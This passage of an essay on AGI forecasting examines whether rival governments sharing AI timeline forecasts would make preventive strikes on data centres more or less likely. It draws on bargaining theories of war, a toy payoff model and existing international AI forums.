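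This favours the experts, but it doesn't show that they understood technology better. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. A general habit of expecting fast progress would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on hydrogen.

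The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to forecasters' long-run views, so neither group could use the scores to show that its estimate for 2100 was more credible.

### Whether fast progress narrowed the gap

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to follow opinions over time. Its monthly surveys ask computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the general public, what they believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

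In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average predictions in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and include only people who answered both times.

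| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Every group raised its forecasts, and the gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half. Superforecasters moved most after a year of rapid progress, which makes sense because the sceptics of 2023 had found demonstrations more persuasive than theory. The public's forecasts barely rose, which left it further from both groups than before. Elected leaders may think more like the public than like the panel's experts.

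Some people also moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Of those who answered twice, 15% raised their prediction by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of these changes may be carelessness, since few people remember exactly what they wrote nine months earlier. But they still suggest that the same year of news can lead one person to expect much more from AI and another much less.

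In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expected date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters had been the ones with the later date, expecting advanced AI 14 years after the experts did. The questions and the people were different, so changed minds may explain only part of that reversal.

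The people with the shortest timelines also moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. During the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Fast progress therefore brought experts and superforecasters closer together, at least on AI's effects by 2040, but it didn't remove the wider disagreement. The panel had not forecast AGI in this form before, so nobody can tell whether the gap between its forecast and Kokotajlo's grew or shrank. The survey closed in May, before the advances in mathematics that changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Kokotajlo and Erdil were still far apart in late November.

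### Three sources of disagreement

Forecasters can disagree because they define AGI differently, because they have seen different evidence, or because they have different models of how progress works.

Forecasts can depend more on how AGI is defined than on who is answering. After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who replied gave it a 13% chance by 2070, although Hadshar shows that the same people had given "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. The institute also describes its own 2026 question in two ways. The main text requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of each non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful tasks, while a footnote requires it to beat the best human on the vast majority.

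When forecasters mean different things by AGI, more evidence can't settle their disagreement, because each may be right about the system they have in mind. They have to agree on a definition first. That is fairly easy for a survey, but rival governments may care about different milestones. A common definition would then produce a shared forecast of something only one of them worries about.

Sharing evidence helps forecasters agree when one knows something another doesn't. Such differences in knowledge probably explained little of the disagreement in either experiment, since participants could read mostly the same research and spent weeks explaining it to each other. Governments have more to share, and learning about a laboratory's unreleased model or a secret data centre could change a rival's forecast if the rival believed what it was told.

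Disagreement is hardest to resolve when forecasters have different models of progress. The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks AI can reliably complete, are an example. When the spring survey opened, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. Those forecasts imply that the length would double about every seven months during 2026, then take more than two years to double again. The two medians may not match any one expert's view, but they suggest many experts expected a sharp slowdown.

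Kokotajlo thought the time horizon was doubling every four months, which would take it from 1.5 hours to 8 hours in about ten months. Two forecasters can accept every measurement METR has published and still give dates for AGI that are years apart, if one expects the trend to continue and the other expects obstacles. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same data and have built a model together, but their medians were still two years apart after the update.

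The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) traces such differences to what people compare AI with. The federation, founded by scientists who built the first atomic bombs, describes three camps:

- The "mirage" camp considers AI overhyped and compares it with cryptocurrencies or earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment.
- The "normal technology" camp compares AI with electricity, which changed the economy only as factories reorganised around it.
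- The "autonomous power" camp thinks AI could greatly surpass people within years, and finds a closer parallel in biological evolution.

The camps also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some extrapolate benchmark trends, while others look at jobs data or at how slowly hospitals and armies adopt new tools. When a new model gets a record score and a company abandons its AI project in the same week, each camp can find support for its view. Some may be talking about the model and others about the organisation using it.

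Evidence can still eventually discredit a model of progress. If AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, for example, it would be hard to maintain that its abilities are an illusion. But that result would leave open how quickly AI will change offices, factories and armies, which is most of what the other two camps disagree about. Participants in the 2023 collaboration expected their best evidence by 2030 to close only about a twentieth of their disagreement. According to some theorems, ideally rational people who share their opinions must come to agree, but these forecasters didn't behave like such people.

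### Whether near-term agreement is enough

Policymakers may not need forecasters to agree about 2050 or 2100. In the tournament, forecasters who differed greatly about the danger of AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, and both experts and superforecasters considered AI a priority for more resources. One sceptic quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and called for the same policy.

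The Federation of American Scientists likewise lists measures that several camps could support for different reasons. Governments could improve the testing of AI systems, require developers to disclose more about what their models can do, and hire people who can interpret this information. Someone who thinks AI's promise is illusory might want better tests to expose exaggerated claims, while someone who fears AI gaining power and acting on its own might want them to give warning of that danger.

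This reply works well when a policy is worthwhile under every plausible timeline, as protecting a data centre or backing up model weights probably is. It works less well for judging an attack. Two governments could agree that AI will complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, yet one could expect AGI in 2029 and the other in 2045. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the first might think a six-month delay had nearly decided the race, while the second might think it had changed little.

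Near-term indicators might still help those governments if both chose them. The 2023 participants' favourite cruxes overlapped so little that a list drawn up by one side would have done little to change the other's mind. A joint list would need questions whose answers each side had said in advance would change its mind. METR's test for self-copying AI would have done this for both groups.

Participants in the collaboration also learned to summarise their opponents' arguments well without accepting them, which convergence figures don't measure. Their understanding had limits, and one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. But an attacker often goes wrong by assuming that its target shares its timeline, and it could avoid that mistake by learning what the target believes,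 without changing its own forecast.

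## Whether shared forecasts would make rival states less likely to fight

An attacker that knows when its target expects AGI can better predict how the target will respond to a strike. A shared forecast, meaning an estimate of AI progress that rival governments produce together or both accept, would also lead both sides to put a similar value on the same delay. Whether this would make them less likely to fight depends on why states fight. Political scientists have studied that question for decades, mostly without considering AI.

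### Why governments miss a bargain

War destroys lives and money, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would give the winner all of it but cost each state $20. If both give themselves an even chance of winning, each expects to get $30 from a war (half of $100, minus $20), so any division that leaves both with more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

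Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. In an information problem, each side has secrets about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to lie about them. In a commitment problem, both sides know of a settlement they prefer to war, but one of them would later have an incentive to break it and nobody could stop it. Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but finds this explanation weaker because governments can usually offer something else in exchange.

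Talking alone doesn't solve an information problem. In 1914 German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia whether they would fight if Austria attacked Serbia, but would have had little reason to trust the answers. Governments exaggerate their resolve when they want concessions and hide their strength when they are planning a surprise attack. In Fearon's model, a statement that requires no sacrifice generally doesn't change the risk of war, because a state would say whatever got it the best terms.

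Both problems can arise over AI. An attacker with long timelines may strike a data centre because it doesn't know how much the target values the lost months. This is an information problem, and a shared forecast might solve it. A government that is sure its rival will have AGI next year faces a commitment problem. The rival could promise never to use AGI against it, but no court or police force could enforce that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence. Its author thinks both problems add significantly to the risk of war, and that commitment problems add more.

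### Whether rational governments can disagree

Fearon considers three explanations for why both sides might expect to win a war. Nationalism or some other emotion may distort their estimates, their analysts may reach different conclusions about a very complicated question, or each side may know something the other doesn't. Only the last is fully rational by the standard of the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities.

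In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann used this idea to prove a result about disagreement. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, which theorists call a common prior, and then each gets some private evidence. If both know each other's new estimates, know that the other knows them, and so on without end, the estimates must be equal, even if neither person reveals their evidence. If one government raised its probability of AGI within two years from 30% to 60%, a rival that trusted the figure would infer that the first had seen something important and would revise its own estimate.

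Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who start with different priors. The experts and superforecasters who argued about AI for months without agreeing probably had different ideas of how progress works before they saw any of the evidence. Rival governments are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because neither can be sure that the other is reporting its real estimate. Even if they did agree, both could be wrong, because they could share a mistaken prior.

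Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay used similar reasoning in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) to argue that rational states don't fight just because both expect to win. A government about to go to war should treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence that the rival knows something encouraging, and so become less confident. The rival should reason the same way. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this result depends on assuming that either side can prevent a war by declining to fight. If one state can attack whenever it dislikes the other's offer, optimism on both sides can cause a war.

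An attack on a data centre is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's case, because the target has no chance to decline. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning is still useful to an attacker. A government that sees its rival guarding a data centre as heavily as a missile base should ask what the rival expects to happen inside it, even if its own analysts think AGI is twelve years away.

### When both sides agree and still fight

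Better information can also bring a war closer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. At first the British government didn't know how much Adolf Hitler wanted, and made a series of concessions it hoped would satisfy him. By August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Britain went to war because it had learned that no concession it could accept would be enough.

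Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even if both states are fully informed. A rising state would like to buy off its rival and can hand over whatever it has now, but the rival also wants to be safe later, when the stronger state will have every reason to break the deal. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem, in which both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would become worthless once the rising state was dominant.

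In Powell's simplest version, both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state then prefers to fight now if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and *d* is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20% of the prize, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. At 40% the rise has to exceed 67 points. If a war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift is large enough, which is one reason to think that two nuclear powers would not deliberately start an all-out war over AGI. An attack that destroyed only 5% would be worthwhile for a shift of little more than 5 points, though the formula fits such an attack loosely because Powell's wars settle the contest for good.

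Speed matters in this model because the two sides can keep renegotiating. Suppose AGI would raise one country's chance of winning a war by 60 points, and a war would destroy 20% of the prize. If the whole shift came in one year, the other country would fight. If it were spread over twelve years at 5 points a year, no single year's change would pass the 25-point threshold, and the rising country could make a small concession each year. Governments that agreed on a long timeline could therefore be safer than governments that disagreed. Agreement on a short timeline, however, might convince both that the dangerous shift was about to happen.

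Powell's formula assumes the shift in power happens on its own, like economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro objected in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If a rival can detect the investment in time, the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from making it, and peace holds. War becomes likely when the government might hide the investment, and a suspicious rival may then attack even if the government never invested. MAIM relies on the same logic, which favours sharing information about what each programme is doing. This logic fits AI companies less well, because they invest for commercial reasons and may not consider how a foreign government will interpret a new data centre.

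In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that can work on nuclear weapons while a rival imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. The rival has little reason to attack while the programme seems far from success, because an attack would bring it losses and the programme may stall anyway. As signs of progress accumulate, the rival becomes more willing to attack or offer a deal. It can also misjudge the programme, and attack after it has stalled or wait until it is nearly finished.

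By this reasoning, an accurate forecast would prevent attacks on programmes that only look close to AGI and encourage attacks on those that are close. Whether it reduced the number of attacks would depend on whether governments had been overestimating or underestimating their rivals' progress. China's leaders seem more likely to underestimate than overestimate how close American companies are to AGI, so an accurate forecast could make an attack more likely.

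### A forecast that removes the surprise

The bell-curve model used earlier can separate the two effects. As before, the target is four months ahead and a strike would set it back six months. Being first is worth 100 units to each side. The attacker expects AGI in about twelve years, so it thinks a strike would raise its chance of being first by 10 percentage points, a gain of 10 units. It assumes the target also expects AGI to be far off and will respond with protests and minor sanctions, which would do the attacker 5 units of harm. In fact the target expects AGI in about a year, thinks it would lose 82 units from the strike, and would retaliate in ways that do the attacker 40 units of harm. The figures for harm from retaliation are invented.

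| What the governments believe | Attacker's expected gain | Retaliation it expects | Actual retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different timelines, and the attacker doesn't know it | 10 | 5 | 40 | It strikes and is shocked by the response |
| Different timelines, and the attacker knows it | 10 | 40 | 40 | It doesn't strike |
| Both expect AGI in about a year | 82 | 40 | 40 | It strikes and accepts the response |
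| Both expect AGI in about twelve years | 10 | 5 | 5 | It strikes and the response is mild |

If both states share a short forecast, the attacker no longer misjudges how badly the target will take a strike. But it still goes ahead, because it now agrees that a six-month delay is decisive. It would be less dangerous if it kept its long timeline and learned that the target had a short one.

Even when both expect AGI in a year, a bargain would serve them better than a strike. Suppose the target promised the attacker half of whatever AGI brought. The attacker could then expect about 51 units by waiting, compared with 44 by striking (84 units from an 84% chance of being first, minus 40 lost to retaliation). The target could expect 49, compared with 16 after a strike. But the target would have to hand over the attacker's share only once it had AGI, when the attacker might no longer be able to force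 it to. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which a better forecast would not solve.

The fourth row is not peaceful either, because governments that agree AGI is distant may come to tolerate occasional strikes.

### Kreps's case for aligning forecasts

Sarah Kreps argues for openness in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals' systems can do or what those rivals would fight over. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to watch than missiles because so much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters. Companies may also move at a pace their governments didn't choose.

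Kreps therefore argues that fast, visible progress towards AGI could be safer than a long, secretive approach. To revise their expectations step by step, governments would need to see indicators such as published test results, the size of training runs and data centres' electricity use, but they would not have to open their laboratories.

Kreps writes that as crises speed up, "aligning forecasts becomes more important than aligning intentions". These forecasts are mainly about what would happen in a crisis, such as how a rival would interpret a blockade, and only indirectly about when AGI will arrive. Kreps expects AGI to help produce them. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but agree on how to test them, what assumptions to use and what form the results should take. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences of a move would give diplomats a starting point.

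This proposal suits the problem in the table better than a shared date would. Two governments could simulate a strike on a training site and find that the side with short timelines would probably go to war over it. An attacker with long timelines would then know what to expect, as in the second row, without having to accept its rival's view of AGI.

Governments can't rely on AGI for guidance in the years before it exists. Kreps expects systems with some of its abilities to come earlier, so simpler simulations might still help. Mueller, writing in the same volume, doubts that even AGI could reliably predict decisions to go to war, because so many factors affect them and there are few past examples to learn from. Kreps also acknowledges that leaders might treat a model's output as neutral truth. If both governments relied on simulations with the same flawed assumptions, they could agree on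 a prediction and both be wrong.

The argument for speed depends on Kreps's 2025 estimate that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Shortening such a long period of suspicion might well be worthwhile. But if AGI is a year or two off, as Miles Brundage forecasts, the period of suspicion will be short whatever governments do, and hurrying would mainly leave less time for the crisis planning that Kreps wants. Brundage considers speed dangerous in itself because companies in a close race cut corners on safety. The volume's editors add that the same competition may make governments and companies less willing to be open.

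### How agreement could raise the danger

Burdette and Demelash find that preventive attacks are most likely when leaders expect fast, decisive gains. In Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI may become, they may make an attack more likely, but if they say little, leaders will be unprepared. Clark thinks much depends on how quickly AI spreads through economies and armed forces. Leaders who expect slow adoption will feel they have time to catch up, so they will have less reason to attack.

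A short timeline isn't enough by itself to cause an attack. In a passage that Import AI quotes, Burdette and Demelash's paper says leaders might be tempted to gamble on force, but they would have to believe both that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies "committed to their destruction" and that they could prevent this without starting a general war. A joint forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 doesn't address either belief. Governments that trusted each other a little more might respond calmly to the same forecast.

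Mueller, who wants the leading country to avoid overselling AGI, doubts that the American government could control the message, because its voice is small compared with those of companies, which have strong reasons to make impressive predictions when they want investors. A Chinese official can dismiss a chief executive's prediction of AGI within two years as salesmanship, but would find it harder to dismiss the same prediction from an official panel that included Chinese scientists.

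In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against racing to build superintelligence and against spreading the idea that a race has already begun. They warn that a country that races could lose, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war but may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues still want experts' warnings about AI taken seriously. They see little sign that China is racing now, but think it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. A joint forecast that AGI will arrive early could help spread that story.

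However, disbelief in AGI protects against war only until events change a government's mind. Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warns that events could force decision-makers to respond this decade, and recommends preparing beforehand whether or not they are optimistic about the technology. A government that had ignored AGI for years might have to decide within days how much a rival's lead mattered and whether to attack.

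Predd and colleagues found that players in the Two Moonshots exercise who wanted an aggressive response would have had to bypass normal procedures. A sudden change of forecast could push real officials towards doing the same. If a government's estimate of the time to AGI fell from twelve years to three over several years, it could protect its data centres, practise its procedures and get to know its counterparts, but it would have no time for this if the estimate fell from twelve years to one during a crisis.

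The weight this reply deserves depends on when AGI will arrive. If it is close, rival leaders will probably notice eventually, so telling them early brings the danger forward but gives them longer to prepare. If it is distant, a mistaken short forecast creates a danger that might otherwise not have arisen for decades. Forecasters should therefore share a wide range of dates and revise it often, even though politicians would prefer a single year.

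A shared forecast might also be safer if it covered the dangers that AGI poses to everyone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a mathematical model of the race to include risks such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, if both sides thought these dangers reduced the value of being first from 100 units to 40, an attacker would gain about 33 units from a strike under short timelines and lose 40, so it would have no reason to attack in order to win the race. But the same forecast might give it another reason to attack if it feared that the target would lose control of its AI.

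### Bodies that could produce a forecast

Governments already have places where they could discuss AI progress, but none was set up to agree on when AGI will arrive.

| Body | What it covers | Who takes part | Dates for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Independent experts, with an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations | Gives no single date |
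| UN scientific panel on AI | Research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses | 40 experts serving as individuals | Its mandate doesn't ask for one |
| US–China channel | AI, with topics for the governments to decide | Representatives of the two governments | Not part of the leaders' reported instruction |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, and about 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report recorded that experts disagreed over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, so a government that expected AGI in one year and a government that expected it in twelve could both find support in it.

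The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel can collect evidence about how fast AI is improving, but its mandate is civilian, so it cannot assess what six months would be worth to an army. The United States may also be reluctant to accept a forecast from a body it opposed.

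Of the three, only the channel with China would let the governments that might fight each other talk directly. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up the channel. CNAS recommends that Washington use such talks to discuss the possible arrival of AGI. Officials could explain what their governments would do, which independent scientists cannot, but they would also have strong reasons to bargain over the forecast itself. Either government could also suspend the talks when it most needed them, during a dispute about chips or Taiwan.

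The United States and China have shown that they can agree on something useful without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes sense whether AGI is one year away or thirty.

Scientists from both countries could work through the scientific bodies to agree on how to measure progress and publish the results, leaving each government to draw its own conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The channel could then deal with the sensitive question of how each government would react if the measurements rose quickly or if somebody attacked a data centre.

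### Dates, indicators and the value of a delay

A forecast date for AGI is the easiest thing for rivals to share, but also the easiest to misuse. Each government would have to say what it meant by AGI, and each would have reasons to distort its forecast. A country in the lead might claim that AGI was far away so that its rival would see no need to attack. It might instead claim that AGI was close to justify a threat of massive retaliation. Its rival would know about both incentives and might ignore whatever date it gave.

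Indicators are harder to fake than forecasts because an outside government can compare a claim about a data centre with satellite images and the centre's electricity supply, and can test any model that a company has released. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that frontier companies publish information about how far AI is automating their research. This information would be especially useful under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because the proposed trigger for sabotage is research that AI does without people.

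Shared indicators would make it less likely that either government was caught completely by surprise, and the two could agree in advance to talk if an indicator passed some level. They could still disagree about when AGI will arrive, since one might expect a trend to continue while the other expected it to flatten. The danger is that both might see the same jump on the same day and start preparing for the worst.

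Secrecy limits how much rivals can share. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why copying nuclear inspections directly would fail. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's armed forces, but one who examined a leading AI model closely enough to verify its uses might learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses, because the same technology has both commercial and military uses. A country that opened up while its rival didn't could also put itself at a disadvantage. Kreps proposes small steps that each side can check, starting with information that gives little away. Total computing power is probably one example, but the location of every important cluster would help an attacker choose targets.

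The third option is for each government to say beforehand how it would value a given delay. For example, Washington might tell Beijing that it would treat any attack that stopped frontier training for more than a month as an attempt to defeat the United States, even if nobody died. If Beijing believed the warning, that would be enough to prevent the strike in the second row of the table, even if the two governments still disagreed about AGI.

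The main obstacle is bluffing. A government that wants to deter attacks has a reason to exaggerate how much it would mind one, so a bare statement may achieve nothing. Fearon points out that leaders can make a statement more believable by taking steps that a bluffing government would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance treaty or risking embarrassment at home if they back down. With AI, a government could pay for backup sites that would be worthwhile only if losing a few months really mattered. It could also write its policy into law, so that its leaders would be embarrassed if they ignored an attack.

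Precise commitments also have drawbacks. Mueller notes that an opponent may be able to approach an explicit red line safely, so a threshold of one month's delay might encourage an attack designed to cause a delay of three weeks. The attacker and the target might also disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, because delays are hard to measure. A government could reduce this problem by naming the kinds of site it considered vital instead of a number of weeks, but its rival would then know which sites to attack.

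Stating the value of a delay helps least when both governments already expect AGI within a year. The attacker then knows that six months would be decisive, and the target's statement only confirms that the strike is worthwhile. Protecting the target's ability to recover would do more to prevent an attack. The preventive-attack study that Import AI discusses recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity. If such measures cut the true delay in the example from six months to two weeks, the strike would lower the target's chance of being first only from 98% to 96%. The attacker would gain about 2 units and lose 40 to retaliation, so even a government certain that the race would end next year would have little reason to attack.
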